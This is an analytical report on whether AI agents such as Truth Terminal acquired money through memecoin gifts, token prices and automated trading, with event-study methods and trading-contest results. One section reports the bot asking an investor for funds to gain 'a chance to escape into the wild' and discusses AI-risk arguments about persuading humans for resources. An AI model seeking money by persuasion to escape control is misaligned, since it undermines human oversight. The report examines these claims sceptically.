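Some people have received far more memecoins than Truth Terminal did, without asking for them. The best-known example is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021) report in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* that the anonymous founder of the Shiba Inu coin (SHIB) gave Buterin half of all the tokens when the coin began in August 2020. The founder wrote in a joke prospectus that the coin would survive and grow as long as Buterin did not sell. At least two other dog-themed coins copied the idea, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin donates more than $60M to charity after selling meme tokens*. The teams treated the tokens as good as destroyed because Buterin had over a billion dollars in ether and would have no need to use them.

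The gift also drew attention to the coin. CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin Burns $6B in SHIB Tokens* (2021) says the gift looked like a marketing stunt, and an analysis quoted by Fortune (2021) lists it among the things that attracted speculators to SHIB.

Against the founder's hopes, Buterin sold some of his dog coins in May 2021 and gave about 50 trillion SHIB, worth $1.2 billion on paper, to a COVID relief fund in India. The price of SHIB fell by 33%. A few days later he destroyed another 410 trillion, worth $6.7 billion on paper, and said he would give the rest to charity. Together the two transfers had a paper value more than a hundred times Truth Terminal's peak. Buterin had done nothing to attract the tokens beyond having a famous name and a public address.

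Ayrey is a closer comparison. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reports that in October 2024 he disclosed holding 1.25 million GOAT, all of it from other people. Lazar valued these tokens at over $800,000, and they amounted to nearly two-thirds of the bot's holding. So the same crowd gave GOAT to a human on a similar scale in the same weeks.

Two other cases show that a popular subject does not make a coin succeed. Peter Steinberger, a programmer whose AI assistant Clawdbot became a sensation in January 2026, said he would never issue a coin or accept fees from one. Protos' *Clawdbot creator Peter Steinberger* reports that somebody had launched one anyway and it lost 96% of its value in a day. Lazar writes that shortly before GOAT, someone had launched a coin in honour of Fi, an AI account on X, but it never took off. GOAT had a public endorsement, which Steinberger refused to give.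 That might explain part of the difference, though most memecoins fail with or without an endorsement.

### Did the bot persuade people to fund it?

Sceptics see the affair as a story about crypto rather than AI. In their view, people in one online subculture found a bot funny and sent it tokens, as they had already done with Buterin. Ettinger quotes an X user who puts it bluntly, saying the wallet was full because people sent memecoins for free, and the AI "didn't plan or manipulate anyone." This explains most of the money well, but it is less convincing about the grant, where the bot asked a particular person for funds and gave reasons.

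Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, takes a position between the sceptics and the enthusiasts. He agrees that the bot did not act alone, and calls Ayrey "the agent's agent" for carrying out its wishes. But he still sees a preview of an economy with many AI agents in it. Swarms of bots on X already looked for popular memes and promoted coins based on them, and he thinks their interaction with Fi and Truth Terminal helped drive up GOAT's price. He worries mainly that such combinations are hard to predict, even when each program in them is simple. This argument does not depend on the bot having earned its million.

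A stronger claim is that the bot got resources by persuading people, as one would expect from arguments about AI risk. In those arguments, a capable system with almost any goal would have a reason to seek money, and persuading people to hand it over is one of the easier ways to get it. Ayrey has encouraged this reading. In a summary reproduced by IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*, he describes a "misaligned language model" that persuades a human, and he told the Collective Intelligence Project that the bot had persuaded him to act on its behalf "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness".

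Truth Terminal can get credit for donations that its words brought in, just as a human fundraiser can, even though the donors were crypto speculators with odd tastes.

The risk argument also requires that the bot said those words because they would bring in money. The exchange with Andreessen fits this fairly well. The bot asked for funds, put a price on its needs, and, according to Walker, said it would use the grant to set up a money-making operation and get "a chance to escape into the wild". Language models write this sort of thing easily because their training text is full of stories about AIs that want to escape, but the request had its effect regardless of what produced it.

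GOAT is a much weaker example of the bot posting for profit, because the bot had been posting about Goatse for months before there was any coin to profit from. It also could not see its own balance. Ettinger reports that Ayrey said only on the weekend before the story went viral that he was going to add a way for the bot to check its wallet and act on what it found. People were telling the bot about its wealth in their replies, but without access to its balance it had no good way to learn which posts made it richer.

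During those months, the bot was at least as much a target of manipulation as a source of it. Promoters tweeted at it all day to get it to mention their coins. According to Pirate Wires, it once posted about a token because an account had threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter to reduce its contact with crypto accounts.

Ayrey's statement that the bot persuaded him deserves some weight, because he could refuse, and did so with other posts. But he also had reasons to tell the story this way, since the project is partly performance art and his own GOAT was worth more when people believed in the bot. Kevin Munger, a political scientist at the European University Institute, told Walker that the case points to how people will soon use such tools, "to convince people to send their owners money." On this view, persuasion by AI is a real danger,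 but the operator is the one who profits.

### The gifts against the three tests

The table shows whether each gift depended on what the bot said (choice), whether the bot could spend it (control), and whether it would come again without the hype and novelty (recurrence).

| Gift | Choice | Control | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen's bitcoin | Passes | Fails | Probably fails |
| The first 1.93 million GOAT | Mostly passes | Fails | Fails |
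| Fartcoin | Passes in part | Fails | Fails |
| SCOOP | Fails, since other models wrote the text | Fails | Fails |
| BORI and the hundreds of small airdrops | Mostly fails | Fails | Fails |

The grant most clearly passes the test of choice. Andreessen responded to particular posts and gave close to the amount the bot had asked for. GOAT took its name from the bot's writing and reached the wallet after the bot posted an address, so a bot that posted about different subjects would have received something else or nothing. But the bot's choices explain the arrival of the tokens better than their later value. The price depended on thousands of traders, and the endorsement was one influence among several.

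Fartcoin is harder to judge. The bot supplied the idea, but the 20 million tokens may have come from a promoter who would have sent them to any popular wallet. Knowing who sent them would help, but the sender's identity is not public.

Buterin's case suggests that almost any famous account with a public address would have received the small airdrops. A defender of the bot can reply that Truth Terminal made its own fame. Buterin had helped to found Ethereum, while Truth Terminal started with no followers and won its audience by posting, so the airdrops were a return on fame it had built itself. This is partly right, since people say that an actor earns money from advertisements even though the advertiser is paying for the actor's fame.

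Fame is weak evidence of ability when only the winner gets attention. Many bots post on X, and research papers discuss Truth Terminal because it was the one that became rich. Fi also had a coin and is almost forgotten. If a thousand bots post jokes and one collects $66 million in tokens, its success may be due more to the number of attempts than to its skill. The airdrops also weren't tied to particular posts. After October 2024, promoters would probably have kept sending tokens even if Truth Terminal had spent a month posting about unrelated topics.

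Truth Terminal did not control any of the gifts, because humans managed its wallet. According to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, Ayrey wrote on October 21, 2024 that he was managing the wallet himself and would leave its tokens alone until there was a transparent process for governing them. In early 2025 he set up a foundation, with human custodians, to hold the assets. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* says that he and a finance committee discussed how to manage them. The bot had some influence on spending. According to MDZ, it first used Andreessen's money to pay Ayrey $1,000 for access to an image generator. But Ayrey had to agree to the purchase and send the payment.

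The recurrence test is the most interesting one here because people did repeat part of what happened. They sent tokens to Buterin four years before GOAT and to Lobstar Wilde sixteen months after it. The habit of sending memecoins to well-known addresses seems durable, and a future agent with a large following can expect some. But it could not count on those tokens being worth much, because GOAT buyers were paying for a particular story. Blockworks wrote at the time that investors could justify choosing this coin over millions of others because AI agents had spent months bringing it about. One spelling error sank the price while people doubted that story. The grant did not depend on a token price, so it would have held its value in a flat market. But Andreessen wanted to know that the bot was truly autonomous before he paid, and a human with the same jokes and spending plans would probably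 not have got $50,000.

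## Token prices and the crypto market cycle

Most of the money credited to Truth Terminal came from price rises in tokens it already held. A rise counts towards what an agent acquired only if the token did better than it would have without the agent, and in late 2024 many similar tokens were rising together. Economists use event studies to separate the effect of news from that of a rising market, comparing an asset's return after the news with the return expected from the market's movement.

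### The market model

An event study starts from an equation called the market model:

R = α + β·R_m + ε

R is the token's return over a period such as a day, and R_m is the return of the whole market, or of one sector, over the same period. Beta (β) measures how strongly the token moves with the market. A token with a beta of 1.2 tends to move 1.2% in the same direction when the market moves 1%. Alpha (α) is the token's average return when the market is flat, and ε is the remaining, unexplained part of the return.

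The researcher estimates alpha and beta from ordinary trading before the event, then picks an event window, which is the hours or days around the news. The abnormal return is the actual return in that window minus the predicted one:

AR = R − (α + β·R_m)

*Pricing the Unprovable* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to the cryptocurrency Zcash, whose developers had found a serious flaw in its privacy system. The study used 335 hours of prices from before the discovery, with bitcoin standing in for the market. On June 4, 2026, the team that had disclosed the flaw said nobody could rule out that someone had already exploited it. Over the next 24 hours, Zcash's return was about 16 percentage points lower than expected from bitcoin's movements, a larger shortfall than in any 24-hour stretch of the earlier period.

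But Zcash had also done 13 points worse than predicted in the 24 hours before the statement, so Cha and colleagues do not claim that the statement caused the fall. A claim that an AI's post caused a price jump needs the same check of the hours before the post.

### Why large moves need logarithms

Suppose a token gains 300% in the month after its agent goes viral, while other agent tokens gain 150%. If the token's beta against that sector is 1.2 and its alpha is zero, its expected gain is 180%, which leaves an abnormal return of 120 percentage points.

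A log return is the natural logarithm of the new price divided by the old one. In logs the calculation is

AR = ln 4 − 1.2 × ln 2.5 = 1.386 − 1.100 ≈ 0.287

The sector's rise alone would have roughly tripled the token's price, since 2.5^1.2 is about 3.0. The price quadrupled, so it ended only about 33% above the predicted level (e^0.287 ≈ 1.33).

The 120 points look so much bigger partly because they are a percentage of the token's low starting price, and partly because of compounding. Beta describes small daily moves. A token that rises 1.2 times as much as its sector every day ends the month at 3.0 times its starting price, whereas applying 1.2 to the sector's gain for the whole month gives 2.8 times.

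Percentage returns can also imply impossible losses. If the sector loses 90%, a beta of 1.2 implies that the token loses 108%. With log returns, the implied loss is about 94%. The choice hardly matters for daily moves of a percent or two, but agent tokens have often moved far more.

The result depends heavily on beta:

| Beta | Predicted rise | Token compared with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.1 times | 92% above |
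| 1.0 | 2.5 times | 60% above |
| 1.2 | 3.0 times | 33% above |
| 1.5 | 4.0 times | 1% above |
| 2.0 | 6.3 times | 36% below |

Alpha can distort the result just as much. If the researcher estimates it during a boom in which the token gained an extra 1% a day, the model carries that drift forward and adds 0.30 to the predicted log return over 30 days, which eliminates the abnormal return.

Even with the right alpha and beta, an abnormal return of 33% over 30 days may be noise. *The Influence of ChatGPT on Artificial Intelligence Related Crypto Assets* (Saggu and Ante, 2023) reports a standard deviation of about 9% in the daily returns of 16 AI-related tokens. If daily moves are independent, the standard deviation over 30 days is about 0.50 in logs, so a 33% abnormal return (0.287 in logs) is little more than half a standard deviation. The same abnormal return within three days would be nearly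 two standard deviations. An event study of a single token can therefore detect only very large or very quick effects.

### Which market to compare with

The market model accounts for only one outside influence, the overall crypto market. Liu, Tsyvinski and Wu (2019), in *Common Risk Factors in Cryptocurrency*, tested the model on 1,707 coins from 2014 to 2018 and found that exposure to the overall market explained very little of why some groups of coins earned more than others. Size and momentum explained much more. The smallest fifth of coins beat the largest fifth by 3.4% a week, and coins that had risen most over the previous one to four weeks beat those that had risen least by 2.5% to 4.1% a week.

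*Open Crypto Asset Pricing* (Stoeckl, 2026) has since extended the data to May 2026. The size effect almost disappears when Stoeckl sorts only the coins that investors could realistically buy, but short-term momentum remains.

A token whose price was already rising when its agent did something impressive would probably have risen a little further anyway. Correcting for this momentum usually makes little difference to an earnings story, because the effect is only a few percent a week, while a token in such a story might quadruple in a month. Liu and colleagues also found no significant momentum among the smaller half of coins, which includes most agent tokens.

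The choice between a broad index and a sector index matters more, because it determines whether a token's abnormal return includes any general enthusiasm for AI tokens. Measuring against the whole crypto market leaves that enthusiasm in the return, since AI tokens barely affect the broad index. Cambridge Judge Business School puts AI and computing tokens at 1% to 2% of the market. Using other agent tokens as the benchmark removes the shared enthusiasm and leaves only what set this token apart.

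A sector index should leave out the token under study. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) studied a group of agent tokens in which ai16z, the token of a project that presented itself as an AI-run investment fund, made up more than 80% of the combined peak value. Comparing ai16z with an index of the whole group would mostly mean comparing it with itself.

Truth Terminal's defenders can reasonably object that subtracting the gains of a sector index hides some of the bot's effect. If GOAT set off the craze for agent tokens, the bot partly caused the whole sector's gains. This is a reason to report both comparisons. But the bot would be getting credit for starting a fashion among speculators, which is a different ability from earning money.

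### Tokens with no past

Truth Terminal's posts inspired somebody to launch GOAT, so the token has no earlier prices from which to estimate a beta. Missing price history can be a problem even for large companies. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an event study of how news about AI agents affected share prices, left out the payments company Fiserv because the public data source had no stable price history for it.

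One solution is to use matched controls. For a new memecoin, these would be tokens that launched on the same site in the same week, with similar pools and early trading, but with no AI attached. If the agent's token quadrupled while the typical control tripled, the agent's token finished a third ahead. This comparison doesn't require estimating beta. The controls also show how unusual the token's gain was. If 12 out of 100 controls did even better, it was not unusual.

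The controls have to include tokens that have stopped trading. Comparing the agent's token only with tokens that still trade today makes it look worse than it was. The opposite bias is harder to remove, since the agent's token is usually studied only because it became famous.

Another solution is a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of other tokens. The researcher chooses weights w₁, w₂ and so on, none of them negative and all adding up to one, so that the mix

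w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

follows the token's own returns as closely as possible before the event. The gap that opens up afterwards is the estimated effect. Since the weights come from the token's past, this cannot measure an event that created the token. It can measure a later one, such as an endorsement or a blunder a month after the launch.

Both kinds of control assume that the event didn't affect the prices of the other tokens. *Not so agentic*, a newsletter Peterson wrote during the boom, described agent tokens as sucking the air out of the market while nearly everything else fell. If speculators sold other memecoins to buy agent tokens, the craze pushed the controls down, and the gap between the agent token and the controls overstates the gain. If the craze raised the prices of copycats among the controls, the gap understates it.

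Using controls is still much better than not using them. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* reports that around the time of AI-agent news on February 24, 2026, trading volume roughly doubled at companies that sell services. It also roughly doubled at the control companies, so the jump is little evidence that the news affected service companies in particular.

### Thin trading and fake trading

Suppose the sector rises 10% on Monday, but a token doesn't trade until Tuesday, when its price catches up just as its agent posts something popular. Under the market model, the delayed rise counts as an abnormal return and is wrongly attributed to the post. Liu and colleagues measure such delays by checking whether the market's returns from one and two days earlier improve the prediction of a token's return.

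Using the last known price for days without a trade makes the problem worse, because it adds days on which the token's price seems unaffected by the market. Yu and colleagues fill gaps this way to value people's wallets, where it does less harm. They also cap the extreme prices that trades on decentralised exchanges can produce.

Researchers often exclude tokens that hardly trade. Saggu and Ante, for example, required at least $20,000 of daily volume. But wash trading can cheaply push a token with almost no real trading over that threshold, and the price then depends on the plans of whoever is doing the wash trading. A beta estimated from such prices is useless, and the problem may not be detectable from the statistics alone.

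### AI tokens after the release of ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, the tokens of AI-themed crypto projects rose sharply, although the projects had no direct connection with ChatGPT. Over about two weeks, Fetch.ai's token rose 50% and SingularityNET's rose 20%, while bitcoin gained 1%.

Saggu and Ante compared 16 AI tokens with 15 of the largest other coins from October 2022 to January 2023. Using synthetic difference-in-differences, they weighted the other coins so that their trend before ChatGPT's release ran parallel to the AI tokens' trend, then compared how much each group changed afterward. They estimate that the release added 10.7% to 15.6% to the AI tokens in the first month and 35.5% to 41.3% over two months. For a broader group of 86 tokens, many with a looser link to AI, the two-month effect was 9.8% to 13.2%.

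A simpler version of the test, without the weights, gave mixed results. In this version, Saggu and Ante found no significant effect after adjusting for market capitalisation and trading volume. That is weak evidence against an effect, because capitalisation rises with the price, so adjusting for it removes much of the rise the test is meant to measure. Adjusting for volume is also a problem, since excited buyers raise volume and price together.

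Beta, a token's sensitivity to the overall market, is a better reason for caution. The AI tokens were about twice as volatile as the controls, and crypto market sentiment recovered from mid-January 2023, so some of the second month's effect may be the ordinary response of riskier tokens to an improving market.

Saggu and Ante also looked at who was buying. Before the release, Google searches for AI had no clear relationship with the tokens' returns. Afterwards, returns in the narrower group rose with searches, while returns on the large non-AI coins did not. News wires that professional investors read had much weaker effects, which suggests that the buyers were amateurs.

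Attention affects crypto prices more generally. In *Risks and Returns of Cryptocurrency* (2018), Liu and Tsyvinski found that measures of investor attention strongly forecast returns. In a World Economic Forum summary of the research, *What are the risks and returns of cryptocurrencies?* (2018), they report that a one-standard-deviation rise in weekly Google searches leads to a 1.84% increase in bitcoin's return.

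The owners of AI tokens in 2022 made money because a company unrelated to their projects released a popular product. An abnormal return can therefore be real and carefully measured without being evidence of the ability of the project behind the token. An agent's token is a little different because the agent may have attracted the attention itself, in which case the price rise could partly pass the choice test. But LOBSTAR also jumped after its agent gave away a fortune by mistake. If a token rises as much after its agent's mistakes as after its successes, traders are responding to the attention rather than to how well the agent performs.

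### The boom and bust in agent tokens

The craze for agent tokens began around GOAT's launch in October 2024. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that their combined market capitalisation was about $8.6 billion by December. Blockworks' *AI agent sector suffers 44% market cap wipeout* (2025) reports a peak of about $20 billion on January 6, 2025, and a fall to $11.3 billion roughly a week later. The two sources may cover different sets of tokens, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the growth.

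The wider market explains neither the boom nor the crash. Agent tokens rose while most others fell. The Block's *AI agent tokens reel from a steep market correction* (2025) describes bitcoin as trading sideways during the week of the crash. The total crypto market did not peak until January 18, according to Cryptonews (2025), and by then agent tokens had been falling for twelve days. The sector far outperformed a broad index during the boom and far underperformed it during the crash.

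The tokens look much alike when compared with each other, though. Yu and colleagues give peak dates for ten agents, and six of them fall between January 2 and January 14, 2025. A shared craze is a much simpler explanation than six agents all doing their best work in the same two weeks.

The token of AIXBT, an agent that posts market commentary, fell less than most in the crash. It fell 28% in a week, according to Blockworks, while the sector fell 43.5% from its top. Its price was therefore about 27% higher than if it had a beta of 1 and had fallen as much as the sector. Traders may have valued AIXBT's commentary, or the token may have had a beta of about 0.6, which would explain the whole difference. A week of prices is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

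Single days are even less informative. ForkLog's *AI-agent token market cap drops nearly 17%* reports that agent tokens lost 16.6% on a day when the whole market lost 6%. The sector was already in a slump of its own, which probably caused some of the loss, so the apparent beta of nearly three probably overstates its sensitivity to the market.

The agent tokens that Yu and colleagues followed fell by an average of 93% from their peaks. SOL, the currency of the blockchain that many of these tokens used, fell 54% from peak to trough between October 2024 and November 2025. Yu and colleagues call the agent tokens' fall nearly twice as severe, but the gap is wider when measured by what remained of each dollar, which was 7 cents for agent tokens and 46 cents for SOL. If the agent tokens had a beta of 1.2 relative to SOL, about 39 cents would have remained. A beta of about 3.4 would be needed to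 account for the whole loss. This calculation is rough because it averages tokens with different peak dates and measures each from its peak.

Smaller tokens of every kind did badly in 2025. ForkLog reports that the total value of AI tokens, a wider group that includes computing networks, fell 76% in about a year, from a record $69.9 billion in December 2024 to $16.8 billion.

| Comparison | Change during 2025 | AI tokens relative to it |
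|---|---|---|
| Total crypto market | Down 10.4% | About 73% lower |
| Index of 50 mid-sized and very small tokens | Down nearly 70% by early December | About 20% lower |

Most of the apparent AI crash in 2025 was a crash in small tokens, although the periods compared do not match exactly and a sector's total capitalisation changes when tokens join or leave it. The first comparison comes from CoinGecko's *2025 Annual Crypto Industry Report* (2026) and the second from Bloomberg's *Crypto Reels From a $200 Billion Crash as Casino Crowd Moves On* (2025).

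Business at the companies behind the boom also shrank. After the crash, Virtuals Protocol, a platform for launching agents with their own tokens, was adding fewer than ten agents a day, according to The Defiant, and its own token had lost 78% of its value. Its quarterly fees fell more slowly, from $20.6 million at the end of 2024 to $7 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to DefiLlama's *Virtuals Protocol (VIRTUAL)*. Those fees include a share of trading in agents' tokens, so they measure speculation more than the agents' useful work.

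Yu and colleagues examined 925,323 wallets holding the tokens of 11 agent projects and found that about 62% lost money. The top 1% of the winners took 81% of all the gains. Together, the holders had paper gains of more than $2 billion at the peak but a loss of $191.7 million by the end of February 2026.

### What was left by September 2026

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Web3 × AI Agents*, cover the longest period, with snapshots from April 6, 2025 and September 1, 2026. On the second date, they count 979 agent tokens worth $16.03 billion. Their broad definition of an agent token includes infrastructure such as NEAR Protocol, a general-purpose blockchain, but excludes 216 tokens that the data site CoinGecko listed only as AI memecoins.

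Shen and colleagues followed the 275 tokens they had found in April 2025, and 195 of them (70.9%) were still trading 17 months later. The group's combined value fell 36.4%, from $18.05 billion to $11.48 billion. Very little of the decline came from the 80 tokens that stopped trading, which had been worth a combined $236 million.

The total crypto market fell by roughly 17% over a similar period, from $2.8 trillion at the end of March 2025 (Cryptonews) to $2.33 trillion in mid-2026 (CoinGecko). Relative to the market, the group therefore lost a little under a quarter of its value. That is much less than the 93% in the study by Yu and colleagues, but Shen and colleagues start counting three months after the January 2025 crash, and large infrastructure tokens dominate their totals.

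In a smaller set of 59 surviving projects with known prices, the combined value was 76% of its April 2025 level, but the median project kept only 21.8% of its value. NEAR and Venice.ai, an AI service whose token rose more than twelvefold, made up 70.5% of the remaining value. The other projects together kept 38%. Projects that offer agents for trading and managing crypto kept a median of 9%, although the set included only a few of them.

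Value also became more concentrated. The top ten of the 979 tokens account for 57.8% of the total value. The Gini coefficient is 0.938, on a scale from 0, where every token has the same value, to 1, where a single token has all of it. Nearly 40% of the tokens have a market capitalisation below $100,000.

These figures may understate holders' losses. Market capitalisation rises when a project issues more tokens at the same price, so a project's capitalisation can fall to 38% of its earlier level while its token price falls much further.

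## Trading profits, luck and a rising market

An agent that trades has a better claim to its gains than one whose admirers bid up a token, because the trading agent may have chosen every purchase and sale itself. If it did, the profits pass the choice test. It is harder to show that the profits will recur. They can be expected to recur only if they came from skill, and an agent with no skill can make the same profits through luck or a rising market.

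### What to compare a trading profit with

The simplest comparison is between the agent's profit and what the same starting money would have earned if held passively. An agent that turns $10,000 into $13,000 while bitcoin rises 30% has done no better than somebody who bought bitcoin and held it. If the agent borrowed, the passive holder should borrow too, because an account with positions worth three times its value gains about 30% when the market rises 10%, even without skill at choosing assets or timing trades.

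An active trader can still beat the passive result by a wide margin through luck. To estimate how likely that is, a researcher can simulate a random trader from the agent's own record, keeping the size, borrowing and length of each trade but shuffling the assets and dates. The random trader should also bet on rising prices as often as the agent did, because otherwise an agent that always bets on a rise will look skilled in a boom. Running the simulation 10,000 times, with fees included, gives the range of results an unskilled trader could get. If the agent beats 95% of the runs, that is some evidence of skill.

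Small trading fees can add up to large losses. Suppose each purchase or sale costs 0.05% of the position, and each position is five times the size of the account. Buying and then selling costs 0.5% of the account, so twenty of these round trips made at random would lose nearly 10% on average.

Trading profits also have to cover the cost of the agent's model. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) describes STEWARD, a system that ran for 102 trading days on a $100,000 practice account and used $455 worth of model calls. At that rate a year costs about $1,120, which is 1.1% of a $100,000 account but 11% of a $10,000 one, and few traders could earn back 11% a year.

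### A hamster's trading record

Mr Goxx, a hamster in Germany, traded cryptocurrency with real money in 2021. His owner and a friend had wired his cage so that running in a wheel selected a coin, and running through one tunnel bought it while running through another sold it. He placed his first order on June 12. After a month and 95 orders he was down 7.3%, but by September he was up about 20% and news stories were comparing him favourably with professional investors.

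Bitcoin rose by roughly a fifth between the hamster's first order and late September, so he had about matched a passive holder. One hamster is weaker evidence than 10,000 simulated traders, and he became widely known only after his luck improved. But his results show that a trader can gain 20% in a few months without any financial judgement.

### Turning $50,000 into $1 million by luck

Pash gave Lobstar Wilde $50,000 to turn into $1 million, and CoinGape wrongly credited Truth Terminal with doing the same by investing. The chance that an agent with no skill would succeed is easy to calculate.

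Suppose the agent plays a fair game, in which the average gain is zero, and cannot lose more than it has. It stops when it reaches $1 million or runs out of money. Its average final balance must equal the $50,000 it started with. If p is its chance of reaching the target, then

p × $1,000,000 ≤ $50,000, so p ≤ 0.05

The chance is therefore at most 1 in 20, and a reckless agent can reach that limit. If it bets everything on a coin toss four times in a row, it has a 1 in 16 chance of reaching $800,000. If it then bets only what it needs to reach $1 million, it has a 4 in 5 chance of getting there, so its overall chance is 1/16 × 4/5, or 1/20.

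If 100 unskilled agents try this independently, about five will succeed on average, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. Those five would have $5 million between them, the same amount that all 100 started with, so gambling would have concentrated the money without adding to it.

Fees lower the odds and a rising market improves them. If the assets double on average and the agent does not borrow, the limit becomes 1 in 10. Smaller gains are much more likely. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* quotes Dean Ahrens, 19, who says he took an account from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months with an agent that trades options. In a fair game, up to 37.5% of unskilled traders could do that. Ahrens may have a good strategy, but his result is weak evidence of one, especially because a single trade returned over 500%.

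### Alpha Arena's first season

The best-known live test is Alpha Arena, a series of contests run by the start-up Nof1. In its first season, which began on October 18, 2025 and lasted 17 days, six language models each received $10,000 and traded on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange, without human intervention.

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a test in which six models traded six cryptocurrencies under the same instructions. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices, trading volumes and the state of its account, but no news. It could bet on a coin to rise or fall, hold its position or close it. The bets were perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and let a trader take a position worth much more than the money in the account.

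Two published sets of results agree on the winners but not the losers. The first column of returns below comes from Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), and the second from the balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

| Model | Return (Sina) | Return (ForkLog) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | +4.9% |
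| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | −42.0% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | −57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | −45.6% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | −58.7% |

Together the six accounts lost between 28% and 30%. Sina points out that the season had no bitcoin benchmark, but prices give a rough one. Bitcoin was at about $108,000 on October 19 and within a few percent of that when the contest closed, so a passive holder would have roughly broken even. Qwen clearly beat that, DeepSeek probably did, and the other four did far worse.

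A trade that Nof1 published shows how little skill a model needed to be ahead for a while. Claude had bought bitcoin with 20 times leverage, so its position was 20 times the money set aside for it. By early October 20, bitcoin had risen 2.6% from Claude's purchase price, giving the model a paper gain of $1,756, or nearly 18% of its starting money. Claude's positions were then worth more than seven times its account. Its total return was 23%, slightly above Qwen's eventual winning return, but two weeks later Claude had lost at least 30%.

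Qwen made 43 trades, compared with Gemini's 238, so it paid fees less often. That may be a real advantage, but Qwen also took unusually large positions, which make a very large gain or loss more likely. Nof1 warned during the season that early successes might be luck and reported that the rankings had changed from one test run to the next.

### How long a contest has to last

The Sharpe ratio measures return against risk. It is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of the returns, and analysts usually state it for a year. If S is the annual Sharpe ratio and T is the length of the record in years, then

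t ≈ S × √T

where t is the number of standard errors between the average return and zero. An unskilled trader in a fair game gets a t above 2 about 2.3% of the time, so researchers often treat 2 as a minimum for taking a result seriously.

Alpha Arena's first season lasted 17 days, or 0.047 of a year. The t-statistic is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, so a model would need a Sharpe ratio of about 9.3 to reach t = 2 in that time. A trader with a ratio of 1, which is respectable for a professional fund, would need four years, and a trader with a ratio of 2 would need one year. The season was far too short to identify even an excellent trader. It was also too short to identify a bad one, so the four losses are weak evidence that those models would always lose, although heavy trading costs make it likely.

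A t above 2 is also weaker evidence of skill when many traders take part. If 32 traders have no skill and their results are independent, the chance that at least one has a t above 2 is about 52%.

### Grok's four profits in Season 1.5

Nof1 ran a second contest, Season 1.5, for two weeks from November 20, 2025. Eight models traded tokens that track the prices of American technology shares. Each model had $10,000 in each of four versions of the contest, for a total of $320,000. One version was a baseline, one required strict limits on losses, one showed the models their rivals' results, and one allowed maximum leverage.

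Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the whole portfolio lost about a third of its money, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. Grok 4.20 had the highest average gain, about 12%. Its best result was a 34.6% gain in the version that showed rivals' results. It made 158 trades in that version, while Qwen made 1,418.

Grok's average return understates how unusual its record is. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* quotes Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, as saying that Grok made money in all four versions of the tournament. The other seven models had two profitable results between them. If the six profits had fallen at random among the 32 results, the chance of at least one model profiting in all four versions would be about 1 in 300.

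But the four versions covered the same shares in the same two weeks. A model whose bets happened to suit that period could easily profit in all four, so together the results may be little stronger as evidence than one alone. The other rankings changed a lot between the seasons. Newer versions of GPT and Gemini, two of the heaviest losers in the first contest, came second and third.

Azhang does not think the contests have found a good trader. "LLMs can't really make money by themselves," he told Business Standard, and said they need sophisticated software and data around them to have a chance. Season 2 had not started by November 27, 2026. Sina reports that Nof1 plans to run it longer, test its own model with web search and more time to reason, and add buy-and-hold and a simple momentum strategy as comparisons.

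### Do crypto investment agents make their own trades?

Alpha Arena kept people out of the trading, but outside such contests it is often unclear whether an agent trades at all. Yu and colleagues started with more than 1,900 crypto projects labelled as AI and found 1,035 that presented themselves as trading or investment agents in decentralised finance (DeFi), financial services that run on blockchains. They chose ten of these for close study, favouring large projects and a range of strategies, so the ten are not a random sample.

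Of the ten, only Axelrod, ai16z and Alpha Arena itself actively traded pooled money. Two others put money into passive strategies such as lending for interest, and the remaining five gave advice or simulated trades.

To measure autonomy, Yu and colleagues graded how much of each agent's trading an outsider could see. Four projects, including all three active traders, got the top grade because they had public wallet addresses. Even for these four, the study could not establish whether software had started the trades or a person had signed them. Interviews with developers at two popular agent platforms also cast doubt on the agents' autonomy. The ElizaOS team said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight, and the Virtuals team said that few of its agents had advanced trading abilities.

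The study also examined the treasuries of 11 agent projects, the funds those projects managed. Together they showed a profit of $34.3 million, but the method makes this hard to interpret as evidence that agents can trade. Yu and colleagues inferred trades from changes in daily balances, counting tokens that arrived in a wallet as purchases at that day's price and tokens that left as sales. An airdrop therefore looks like a purchase, and moving tokens to another wallet can look like taking a profit.

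The study recorded a loss for Truth Terminal's treasury, although strangers had given it nearly all of its tokens. The method treated each gift as a purchase at that day's price, so later price falls counted as trading losses. Both this loss and the other projects' gains are weak evidence of how well the agents traded.

Yu and colleagues compared the agents' tokens with holding SOL but did not make the same comparison for the treasuries. The $34.3 million therefore also lacks the benchmark needed to separate trading skill from gains from a rising market.

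### Live tests in 2026

Newer tests have run for longer or with many more agents. The largest, reported in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), covers 3,505 accounts that users funded with real ether in February and March 2026. The agents traded 12 memecoins for 21 days. They all used the same Qwen model, so differences between their returns came from users' instructions and settings, timing and chance, not from differences between models. If none of the accounts had any skill and their results were independent, about 80 would still reach t = 2 by chance, and a company could advertise only those accounts.

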